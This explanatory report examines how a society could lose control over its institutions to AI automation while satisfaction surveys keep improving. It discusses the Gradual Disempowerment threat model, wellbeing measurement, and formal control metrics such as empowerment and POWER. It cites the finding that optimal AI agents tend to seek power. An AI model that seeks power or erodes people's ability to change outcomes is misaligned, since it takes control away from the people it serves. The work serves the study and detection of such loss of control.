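# Detecting loss of human control while reported wellbeing keeps rising

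## What wellbeing and human control mean, and how they can part

Reported wellbeing is what people say, in surveys or ratings, about how their lives or experiences are going. Control is the ability of a person or group to change an outcome, whether or not they use it. The two often rise together, because people who can change a bad service tend to end up with a better one. That link may weaken as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more work and decisions. A society could then grow more satisfied while its members lose the ability to change the arrangements they are satisfied with.

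In a hypothetical town, the council hands bus timetables, building permits, benefit claims and road repairs to an automated system. Within three years the buses run on time, a permit takes a day instead of two months, and residents rate the council higher than ever. In the same period the last planner who understood the permit rules retires, the benefits office closes, and the council lets go the staff who could have rewritten the system's instructions. Elections still take place, and councillors can still vote to restore a bus route, but nobody is left who can put it back into the timetable. A resident who objects to a decision gets a polite automatic reply within a minute, and the decision stands. Nobody seized power, and few residents would say they are worse off, but they have lost every working means of changing these services.

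### What the welfare measures record

A council that wanted to know how the town was doing would probably start with life evaluation. Survey researchers ask people to rate their lives as a whole on a scale from 0, the worst life they can imagine for themselves, to 10, the best. Questions about reported emotion cover a much shorter period, such as whether the respondent felt enjoyment or worry yesterday. An approval rating is narrower still, because it is a user's immediate judgement of one interaction, like the thumbs-up a resident gives when a permit comes through. Income and consumption figures measure what households receive and buy, not how people feel.

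These measures can disagree. In lectures on the standard of living, hosted online by The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compares two poor people. One has more money and eats more, but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Income figures still rank that person higher. The measures can also disagree about whole countries. In 1984 South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 per head and a life expectancy of 70, according to figures from the World Bank's development report cited by Sen (1987) in *Freedom of Choice*.

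All of these measures share another limitation, which matters more for the town. Each records something that has happened (a judgement, a feeling, a purchase) and leaves out what the person could have had instead. Sen finds the same omission in consumer theory. Economists call the range of goods a person can afford the budget set, and economists using the standard theory value that set only by the bundle the person picks from it. If every other bundle disappeared, the consumer would have no choice at all, but on the standard account would be exactly as well off as before. Sen replies that economists have confused how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom adds to the person's wellbeing. Even if the lost options were worth nothing to the consumer, that would not show that the consumer had as much freedom as before.

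### Control as an ability that may go unused

*Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2020) gives the example of Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. The authorities, who could have ordered her to stay in, order her to go out. She does what she would have chosen anyway, but she has still lost something because she now has to go. A record of how she spent her evenings would not show that loss.

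Counting what people do is therefore a poor way to find out what they can do. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives voting as an example. One woman has the legal right to vote, but the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Another could easily vote but chooses not to. Both appear in turnout statistics as non-voters, although only the second has much control over whether she votes.

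A sceptic may worry that this asks too much of people. G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of human life, in which people flourish only by actively choosing everything that happens to them. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) defended Sen by separating choice from preference. Police who keep the streets safe serve the preferences of residents who never give them an order, and doctors can respect the known wishes of an unconscious patient. Pettit argues that people in such cases remain free so long as they get the outcome *because* they prefer it, and would have got a different one had they preferred that. He calls one version of this "virtual" control, in which people leave an arrangement alone only because it suits them, and would step in to have it revised if it stopped suiting them.

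Virtual control separates delegation from loss of control. Before automation, a resident of the town who never attended council meetings could still have had virtual control, provided that a run of bad decisions would have led her to attend and that her attendance would have made a difference. After automation, she may be as ready to complain as before, but her complaints no longer have any effect.

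In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that much of the writing on losing control to AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to choose goals that are within reach but "not a foregone conclusion", and to bring them about dependably. If a resident of the town sets herself the goal of punctual buses, she will see it met, but the buses would have been punctual whatever she wanted, so this is no evidence that she has control. They also insist that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The same resident may pick the hour of her permit appointment but have no influence over the rules for granting permits. A survey question about "having a say" that didn't specify the level would therefore get a positive but nearly useless answer.

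### Sen on agency, Pettit on the kind master

Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, set out the general form of the distinction. The abstract describes two ways of seeing a person, as someone whose life goes well or badly and as an agent, "neither of which can subsume the other". Agency concerns the pursuit of whatever goals a person has, including goals that make their own life worse. Somebody who gives up a promising career to campaign for justice in dangerous places loses wellbeing but exercises agency. For both wellbeing and agency, Sen also separates what people achieve from what they are free to achieve. Control belongs with the freedom to act as an agent, while a satisfaction score is closest to achieved wellbeing, so the two differ on both of Sen's distinctions.

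*Agency and capability expansion* (2014) reports that Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, sees the importance of the concepts but argues against using his distinctions. Whatever their philosophical merits, there is still a practical reason to measure agency and wellbeing separately, because in an index that combined them, better bus service could offset the loss of an effective vote.

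Pettit holds that people are politically free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. This is usually called freedom as non-domination. Arbitrary here means uncontrolled, and on one reading a power is controlled when it answers to the people subject to it. In Pettit's example, a woman gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. He can refuse her tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he holds the key on her terms.

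In the test case of the kind master, a slave owner has the legal right to whip his slaves but is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to read the master's moods and stay on his good side would become freer every year. Pettit and other republicans find that conclusion absurd because the master can still do as he likes, even though the slave's days have improved.

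Pettit's second case is closer to the town. An oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He provides food and excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public travel, and has the seriously ill flown to the best hospitals abroad. He does not mind if people decline his help. His subjects flourish, and may well go on flourishing, but all these benefits depend on his favour. Pettit then supposes that they can make the benefits more secure by flattering the ruler and his circle. Their prospects improve again, but most readers will feel that their position has become worse.

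Several philosophers reply that non-domination is just another name for security against interference, and that a master certain to stay kind takes nothing away. Cohen held that a person has access to whatever they actually have, however it came about. Others point to parents, whose largely unchecked power over small children is part of a good relationship. This last objection seems right, though limited, and it means that a fall in control is not automatically a harm. But measurement can begin before the dispute is settled. Even a person who cares only about future interference needs to know how much power the master holds, because a master's kindness this year is weak evidence that the master will be kind next year.

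Pettit's account fits the town imperfectly, because domination needs a dominator and it is hard to say who that would be. The councillors cannot change the timetable either. Chin and colleagues allow for this case, arguing that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A definition of control based on what people can change, which leaves open who else might hold the power, covers both the ruler's subjects and the town.

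### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a whole society might end up like the town. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people much of what they want, but that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees this. Markets, for example, have supported slavery and still support human trafficking.

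They argue that the systems stay roughly in line with human interests partly because people act on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly, though this is easier to miss, because the systems need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the United States' economic output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone who wants a coffee can get one because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator has to worry about whether the guards will obey. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities.

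AI weakens this second support by offering a cheaper or better substitute for human labour and thought. Firms that keep people in every decision become less competitive than firms that do not, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. The deliberate means of influence then weaken too. Workers have little to gain from striking if their employer can replace them, and consumers without wages have less to spend on the products they approve of. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as is already the case in some states funded by oil.

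Two further steps make the process hard to stop. First, where a system already rewards something bad for people, such as media that hold attention by exploiting psychological weaknesses, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Second, trouble in one system spreads to the others, since companies can turn economic power into political influence and use that influence to gain more economic power. Remedies can also weaken people's control. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are secure but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes meaningfully, perhaps permanently, and that this could plausibly lead to extinction. This could happen without any AI scheming, even if each system did just what its operators asked.

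The steps in this argument are not equally well supported. It is hard to dispute that institutions have depended on human participation. It is a bigger claim that this dependence, more than law or moral conviction, explains why they treat people tolerably. The evidence for that claim is necessarily indirect because, as the paper says, nobody has seen a society without the dependence. The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is weaker still, because it requires every earlier step to hold and every countermeasure to fail. The measurement problem requires much less, since it arises as soon as people's influence shrinks while services stay good.

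### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the economy, labour's share of output falls towards zero, but people live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income. In government, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, while politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on what to legislate, draft the laws, and even tell them what the current law is. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who produce more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, though their cultures are still marginal within the states around them.

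In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run operations outbid them for land and energy, or supply chains for human necessities shrink because people have too little money to sustain them.

The paper predicts that prosperity could mask the relative form. People normally notice that their institutions are going wrong through poverty, crime and failing services, but here poverty and crime would be falling while services improved. Elections and oversight boards would also continue, so checking whether the institutions still existed would reveal no problem. The paper therefore calls for new indicators of human influence. It offers no data to support the prediction, but the prediction follows fairly directly from what the standard measures record.

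Absolute disempowerment should be easier to see, since hunger shows up in consumption figures. But the paper adds that entertainment could be abundant, as could drugs that make pleasant states of mind easy to reach. Reported emotion might then hold up for some time after people's material conditions had begun to deteriorate.

Wellbeing and control can combine in four ways. Both may rise, as when a state that needs educated workers builds schools and becomes a democracy two generations later. Kulveit and colleagues interpret the histories of South Korea and Taiwan partly in this way. Both may fall, as in absolute disempowerment. Control may rise while wellbeing falls, as when a colony breaks away from a neglectful empire. Its new government can be more meddlesome than the old one, and its people could well be less content for a while. Finally, reported wellbeing may rise while control falls,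 as with the town and the slave who has learned his master's moods. This report is about that fourth combination. On a chart of life evaluation or approval, it looks the same as the case in which both rise, so telling them apart requires measuring control as well.

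## Why reported wellbeing can rise while control falls

Residents of the automated town may report higher wellbeing because their services have improved. But three other processes could raise their scores, or hold them steady, even if nothing has improved. Residents may stop wanting what they can no longer have, change what they mean by a score of 7, or say they are content because they are afraid to say anything else.

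### Benefits that arrive before the loss

In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model of the timing of the first process, the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. For part of that period, workers' pay rises while they are losing their place in the economy.

Simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) inspired the curve. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Suh split all work into small tasks and rank them by how hard they are for a machine. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. People can do any task. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Early on, machines do the easy tasks in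 bulk and workers move to the rest. Those remaining tasks limit total output, so employers pay more for them. Eventually too few are left to occupy the workforce, people have to compete with machines for tasks that both can do, and wages fall to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

The arithmetic is manageable if the amounts of labour (L) and capital (K) stay fixed. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers remain scarce as long as *a* is below K/(K + L). If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (any value below 1 makes them complements), output in this phase is 1 / [*a*²/K + (1 − *a*)²/L], and the wage is the extra output from a little more labour. With four units of capital and one of labour, the model gives these values:

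| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At 70%, workers still earn twice what they started with, although their share of output has fallen by more than half. The collapse in wages might not hurt them either, because the model has one representative household that owns the capital as well as supplying the labour, and its total income never falls in this example. Real households that owned enough shares, or received enough support from the state, would be in a similar position.

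Whether wages collapse depends on the assumptions. In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other, and wages collapse as that point approaches. In their business-as-usual scenario, people always have harder tasks left to do, and wages rise indefinitely. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but they recover once investment catches up. Wages can also keep growing if societies reserve enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest.

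The early stage, in which pay rises while labour's share of income falls, requires less unusual assumptions. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI capital raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so labour's share falls by about 1%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows more generally that when labour's share is above the level that maximises wages, further automation lowers the share and raises average pay, though pay may still fall in some sectors. Both results come from models, but statisticians can look for the same pattern in real data by plotting workers' share of income next to their wages. A falling share would show that rising pay was no longer good evidence of workers' importance to the economy. It would not prove a loss of control, because people who own capital or can vote have other means of influence.

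### Wanting less

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social theorist, used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to explain adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit the options a person has left. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, this change happens without the person's awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately train their own desires, as a Stoic might. He objected to the way adaptive preferences form, because preferences shaped by the removal of an option cannot justify removing it.

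A resident of the town who used to argue about bus routes might stop caring where the buses go after two years of polite automatic replies. She would then have one fewer frustrated wish, so she may well rate her life higher.

Sen and Nussbaum approached the subject by studying poverty. Nussbaum (2001) argued in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that satisfying preferences deformed by deprivation or oppression does not make a person better off. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were generally more deprived. The survey cannot show whether this gap reflects lowered expectations, a reluctance to complain, or a different idea of what counts as indifferent health.

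People also do not adapt to everything. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) point out that there is little empirical support for the popular claim that victims of severe accidents soon become as happy as they were before. They note that in the 1978 study usually cited for this claim, the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group. Adaptation may reduce the effect of a loss on reported wellbeing without removing it.

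Elster also suggested telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when the option returns. The town's council could restore a working consultation on bus routes in a few randomly chosen districts. If residents there started to care about routes again, their earlier indifference was probably adaptive, but if they stayed indifferent, other things may have mattered more to them all along.

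Many critics worry that this idea lets officials overrule contented people by saying they are content only because they have adapted. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, from the free-market think tank IEA, makes this charge against Sen. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* makes a related point about theories that count only suitably informed or reflective desires, which is that a stricter standard may let a policy override more of people's actual desires. However, Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics of adaptive preferences would dismiss them entirely.

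The charge is a strong objection to replacing residents' answers with a corrected score, but a much weaker one to measuring control separately. An investigator can accept that a resident is happy with the buses and still ask whether anyone could change the route. Sen's own remedy for adaptation is democratic deliberation, which avoids overruling people but is awkward here because it relies on means of influence that residents may have lost.

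### Using the scale differently

Response shift is a change in the standard people use when they rate themselves. Howard and colleagues coined the term after a communication course changed participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic, so their ratings before and after the course were not comparable. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats the example of a patient who rated her chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain at 5.

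Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, discusses a lottery through which New Zealand admits some Tongan migrants. A few years later, the winners had higher real incomes than the losers but put themselves no higher on a ten-step ladder from poor to rich. When interviewers asked the winners where they had stood in Tonga, they placed their old lives 0.75 of a step lower. They thought they had moved up, but comparing the two groups' current answers would have missed this.

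Losing options could raise reported wellbeing by lowering the top of the life-evaluation scale, which is the best life people can imagine for themselves. Prati and Senik write the reported score as (*h* − *k*)/*d*, where *h* is how satisfied the person actually feels, *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has moved, and *d* is how far the scale has stretched, with values below 1 meaning it has shrunk. Suppose a resident loses options and the best life she can imagine falls from 10 to 8, so that *d* is 0.8, while her feeling stays at 6 and the bottom of the scale stays at zero. Her reported score rises from 6 to 6/0.8, or 7.5, even though she feels no more satisfied than before.

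Researchers have two main corrections. One uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictitious lives that every respondent rates on the same scale. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used them to adjust for differences in how people use the 0–10 scale. If one person gives a described life a 5 and another gives it a 7, the second person is rating more generously. In one comparison of ten countries that Fabian reviews, the adjustment moved Denmark from first place to fifth. Repeating the same vignettes every few years would also help to show whether standards had drifted, as long as people kept interpreting the vignettes in the same way.

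The other correction uses retrospective ratings, in which respondents score their life now and their life some years ago on today's scale. If people gave 7 in 2020 and give 7 again in 2025, but now put 2020 at 8, their wellbeing probably fell even though their reported score stayed the same. Memory errors can distort this comparison. Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that respondents remembered their earlier score as 0.12 points lower than it had been. Prati and Senik therefore allow for an error of that size.

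They then applied the method to bad years. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After correction, their satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps on the 2018 ladder. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by reported scores, despite the lockdowns, but the corrected scores dipped. German scores for 2020 also rose, yet in 2022 Germans rated 2020 below the years before it. War and lockdown both cut people's options sharply, so these cases come fairly close to the feared one, in which reported wellbeing rises while people lose control. The correction can also show a rise that reported scores don't. In the United States, reported satisfaction showed little clear trend between 1959 and 2008, while the corrected figure at least doubled.

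It is unclear how far the corrected series can be trusted. Prati and Senik acknowledge that the data cannot separate a changed scale from a hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations rise with their circumstances and leave them feeling no better. Their correction also assumes that the error in memory is the same size after five years as after two weeks. An experiment on remembered income provides some support for this assumption, but the error may differ between countries; it was above 0.4 in a South African sample. The corrected measure does follow people's lives more closely than the raw scores. Among 990 people in a UK online panel, the yearly change in raw scores had a correlation of 0.34 with whether they said they felt better or worse than a year before. For the corrected changes, the correlation was 0.53 to 0.60. Some of that improvement probably arises because both the correction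 and the check ask people to compare the present with the past.

*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* describes a check that relies on behaviour instead of memory. If people have stretched their scale, their scores should predict the big decisions that unhappy people make less accurately than before. All of these methods estimate only how people feel, so a resident who really is happier would pass every one of them even with no say over anything.

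### Saying what is safe

People may also give a false answer on purpose. A list experiment lets them answer honestly without revealing their individual views. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. Each person in the first group sees a list of, say, three politicians and reports only *how many* they support. The second group does the same with a list that adds a politician people may be reluctant to answer honestly about. If the first group averages 1.1 and the second 1.8, the difference implies that 70% of respondents support the added politician.

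PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's popularity real?* reports such a test from Russia in early 2015. When interviewers asked directly, 86% of respondents in January and 88% in March said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities, and the list experiments also indicated high support. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 and obtained estimates 10 to 20 percentage points below the direct polls. This gap may overstate how many people were hiding their views, because placebo lists, which test whether the method gives the right answer when nobody has a reason to lie, indicated that the estimates were too low. The researchers concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they could not be sure.

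This evidence suggests that approval under an autocrat need not come mostly from fear, and that even a well-designed survey may not measure the fear exactly. Anyone interpreting wellbeing figures from a country whose democratic institutions are weakening has to allow for both. The Russian experiments also concern support for a leader, which is more dangerous to deny than satisfaction with one's own life.

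Misreporting initially seems the least likely of the four processes in the town, because nobody threatens the residents. It would be more likely if the same system ran the survey and decided benefit claims. The council could check for misreporting by having an outside body survey half of the respondents anonymously, then comparing the two sets of answers.

### Would people not miss their control?

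The obvious objection is that people care about control for its own sake. If they do, losing it should make them less happy, and the loss would show up as a drop in reported wellbeing.

The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (1999) scored each canton from 1 to 6 by how many signatures citizens need, how long they have to collect them, and how much new spending it takes to allow a referendum. They then compared these scores with interviews of 6,134 residents in 1992. After adjusting for age, income, employment and other characteristics, they found that each extra point on the index was associated with a 2.8 percentage point higher share of people "completely satisfied" with their lives. The difference between Geneva, which had the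 weakest rights, and Basel Land, which had the strongest, was 11 percentage points.

Frey and Stutzer then asked whether people gained from the better policies that referendums may produce or from taking part, a benefit they call procedural utility. Foreigners in Switzerland live under the same policies as citizens but generally cannot vote. Each extra point on the index was associated with a rise in the share of people reporting complete satisfaction of 3.4 percentage points among Swiss citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. They concluded that about two thirds of the benefit came from taking part. If that is right, taking away people's vote would make them less satisfied even if policy stayed just as good.

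This last step was always weakly supported, because the sample included only 743 foreigners and the difference between the two groups fell short of conventional statistical significance. Later work has also cast doubt on the main result. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger direct democracy, and their residents tend to report higher satisfaction, so language could explain the pattern. Frey and Stutzer controlled for each canton's majority language and still found an effect. But *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and found no robust link after controlling for language, and no effect within the language groups.

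Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, analysed a survey of 5,565 people. None of their 12 models with full controls showed a substantial positive effect of direct democracy on happiness. They did find signs of an effect on satisfaction with how democracy works, which was 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 12 cantonal ballots a year than with one. Between individuals, satisfaction with democracy and satisfaction with life had a correlation of only 0.09. A loss of political control might therefore affect people's answers about politics long before it affected their answers about life, although even this is uncertain. Leininger, in a dissertation using European surveys from 1973 to 2013, found that national referendums had no average effect on satisfaction with democracy.

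Comparisons between countries give the objection more support. Loriente (2025), in *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, used surveys from over 110 countries and found that people with more exposure to democracy felt freer and were more satisfied with their lives. They also had higher incomes and better health, however, so freedom may not explain all of the gain in satisfaction. The World Happiness Report, an annual study based on Gallup's polls, tracks the share of people who are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In its regressions, a country where everybody is satisfied with that freedom scores roughly one point higher on the 0–10 ladder than a country where nobody is. On that estimate, a drop of 20 percentage points in that share would lower the score by about a fifth of a point. Cheerful people may also answer both questions more positively, which would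 make the true effect smaller.

Even if Frey and Stutzer are right, material gains could hide the loss. In their results, people with household incomes of 4,000 to 5,000 francs a month, adjusted for household size, were 9.2 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied than people with less than 2,000. That would offset most of the 11-point difference between Basel Land and Geneva. People could also keep getting procedural utility after they lose control. Foreigners in Switzerland get the policies but can't vote on them. Unlike them, the town's residents can still vote, and they may enjoy it as much as ever until they notice that they can no longer change the policies.

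The objection is strongest for jobs. Frey and Stutzer found that unemployed people were 21 percentage points less likely than employed people with the same income to be completely satisfied, and other researchers have found similarly large effects. If AI first weakens people's influence by putting them out of work, many will be unhappy, and a basic income would not fully make up for that. Wellbeing figures may therefore be more useful for detecting job losses than for detecting a loss of voting power.

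### Asking people whether they feel in control

A survey could ask people directly about control instead of inferring it. The World Values Survey, which covers many countries, asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. This is clearly better than asking only about satisfaction, because respondents can report that their lives are good but that they have little control over them. If felt control falls while life satisfaction rises, the change should be investigated.

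People can feel in control even when their choices change nothing. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket, and others took whichever one the seller handed them. When the seller later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although choosing a ticket did not improve anyone's chances of winning. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

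A second set of experiments is closer to the town's situation. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) asked students to press or not press a button and then judge how much control they had over a green light. In some versions they had none, because the light came on equally often whatever they did. Students who were not depressed judged this fairly accurately when the light seldom came on, but overestimated their control when it came on often or when it won them money. (Depressed students appeared to judge more accurately, but this famous finding has since replicated poorly.) Good outcomes can create a feeling of control, and a resident whose bus always comes on time is in much the same position as a student whose light keeps coming on.

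Felt control can therefore rise for the same reason as satisfaction, and a designer can raise it with menus and preference settings that have no effect on the decisions people care about. People can also feel less control than they have, as when citizens never complain because they underestimate what a complaint would achieve. Narrower questions about specific events reduce the problem. If a survey includes "When did you last try to get a decision changed, and what happened?", somebody can check the answer against the council's records. But this provides little information about the majority of people, who never try.

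### What a wellbeing series can rule out

When a survey includes retrospective ratings and respondents are protected, a steady or rising series can rule out that most people feel much worse than they did, which counts against a widespread collapse in living conditions. It is weaker evidence about minorities. In Frey and Stutzer's data, being unemployed lowered life satisfaction by about 1.6 points on average. If another 10% of the population lost their jobs and nobody else's feelings changed, the national average would fall by 0.16 points, not much more than the 0.12-point error in Americans' recall over a fortnight. To detect such a loss, analysts have to examine the affected groups separately.

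Trends in reported wellbeing help detect a loss of control only to the extent that they would look different if people had lost it. Suppose reported wellbeing rises in eight out of ten towns that automate their services and keep control, and in seven out of ten that automate and lose it. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely, and then saw wellbeing rise, should lower the chance of lost control only from 50% to 7 in 15, or about 47%. A fall would be somewhat more informative, raising the chance to 60%, but that evidence would arrive only after people had become less happy. Approval ratings would be no more useful where developers train a system on them, because the training raises the ratings whether or not people keep control. Improving the satisfaction questions cannot help much while good services produce nearly the same answers in both kinds of town.

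## Formal measures of how much control people have

A measure of control should record what people could bring about if they tried, which satisfaction scores leave out. Computer scientists have proposed at least three ways to quantify this. They had robots and simulated agents in mind, but their definitions are exact enough to show how each would score a resident whose bus service has improved while their say over it has shrunk.

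### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated a person's action as a message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end of the line. If an observer who sees only the later state can tell which action the person chose, the person has influence. The survey *Empowerment* (2013) defines the measure as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards. Channel capacity is the engineer's term for the most information a line can carry. In symbols:

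E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I is the number of bits of information that the later state gives about the action. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, p(a), so the score measures what the person could do, regardless of what she actually does.

When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. Empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state (*Efficient Empowerment*, 2015). A resident whose complaints change nothing is in that position. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Two buttons give 0.53 bits if each does the other's job one time in ten, and zero bits if they swap jobs half the time. Empowerment also seems to matter to people. *Changing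 the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high.

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including differences nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants. The first gives a person seven switches that have no bearing on any of her four possible goals, and blocks the goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories and she has 9 bits of empowerment. The second freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she wants. Only 13 histories are then possible (one of four goals at one of three steps, or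 no goal at all), which gives 3.7 bits. The first assistant therefore scores much higher, even though it blocks all her goals. In the same way, a council app with enough colour themes could score higher than a working right of appeal.

An analyst can avoid this by deciding which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does so with a "sensor" that selects the relevant components of the later state. However, the analyst must then judge what matters, and empowerment was appealing in large part because it didn't require that judgment.

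### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look. In one tiny world they describe, the score never settles, because it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Their own measure, POWER, starts from goals. They represent each goal by a reward function, R, which gives every state of the world a value. For each R they find the best total an agent could collect from where it stands, and they then average over many different Rs:

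POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the highest total reward the agent can attain, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present position, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the value of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets one draw, worth 1/2 on average. An agent who can choose between two states and stay in either gets the better of two draws, worth 2/3 on average. With *n* such options the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.89 for eight options.

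Turner and colleagues wanted to show that capable AI agents would tend to seek power, but the formula applies equally well to people. Its weak point is the prior, the assumed distribution of goals over which it averages. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the prior contains only the wish to be in the dead end, the dead end gets the highest possible score. In the town, this would reintroduce the problem of adaptive preferences if an analyst estimated the prior from what residents currently say they want. Their POWER would then stay the same, or even rise, as they stopped wanting what they could no longer have.

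The pleasantness of the options can also affect POWER. Suppose residents could once get any of eight ordinary timetables, each with a value drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1, and can now get only two, both with values drawn from between 0.9 and 1. POWER rises from 0.89 to 0.97. Used this way, it would rise alongside reported wellbeing while residents lost three quarters of their options. To measure control, it needs a prior that ignores how pleasant the remaining options are.

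### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, drop the values and keep only the chance of success. For a list of goals, *g*, that a person might have, their metric is

W(s) = log₂ of the sum over *g* of V(s, *g*)^ζ

V(s, *g*) is now the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she pursued it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is larger than 1, which reduces the weight of goals she can reach only some of the time.

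In the timetable example, a resident could at first secure any of the eight timetables with probability 1. The eight probabilities add up to 8, and log₂ 8 is 3 bits. After automation she can secure only two, which gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. She has lost 2 bits, whether the two remaining timetables are very bad or better than any the town has run before.

For unreliable goals the exponent matters. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes still gives 1 bit. If she chooses instead between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of outcomes, there are four outcomes and she can reach each with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)², or 1, and W is 0. The three measures agree about certain outcomes, apart from their units, and come apart when chance enters:

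| What the person can bring about | Empowerment | POWER | W (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of eight outcomes, for certain | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| Either of two outcomes, for certain | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Either of two coin tosses over four outcomes | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |
| One fixed outcome, whatever she does | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
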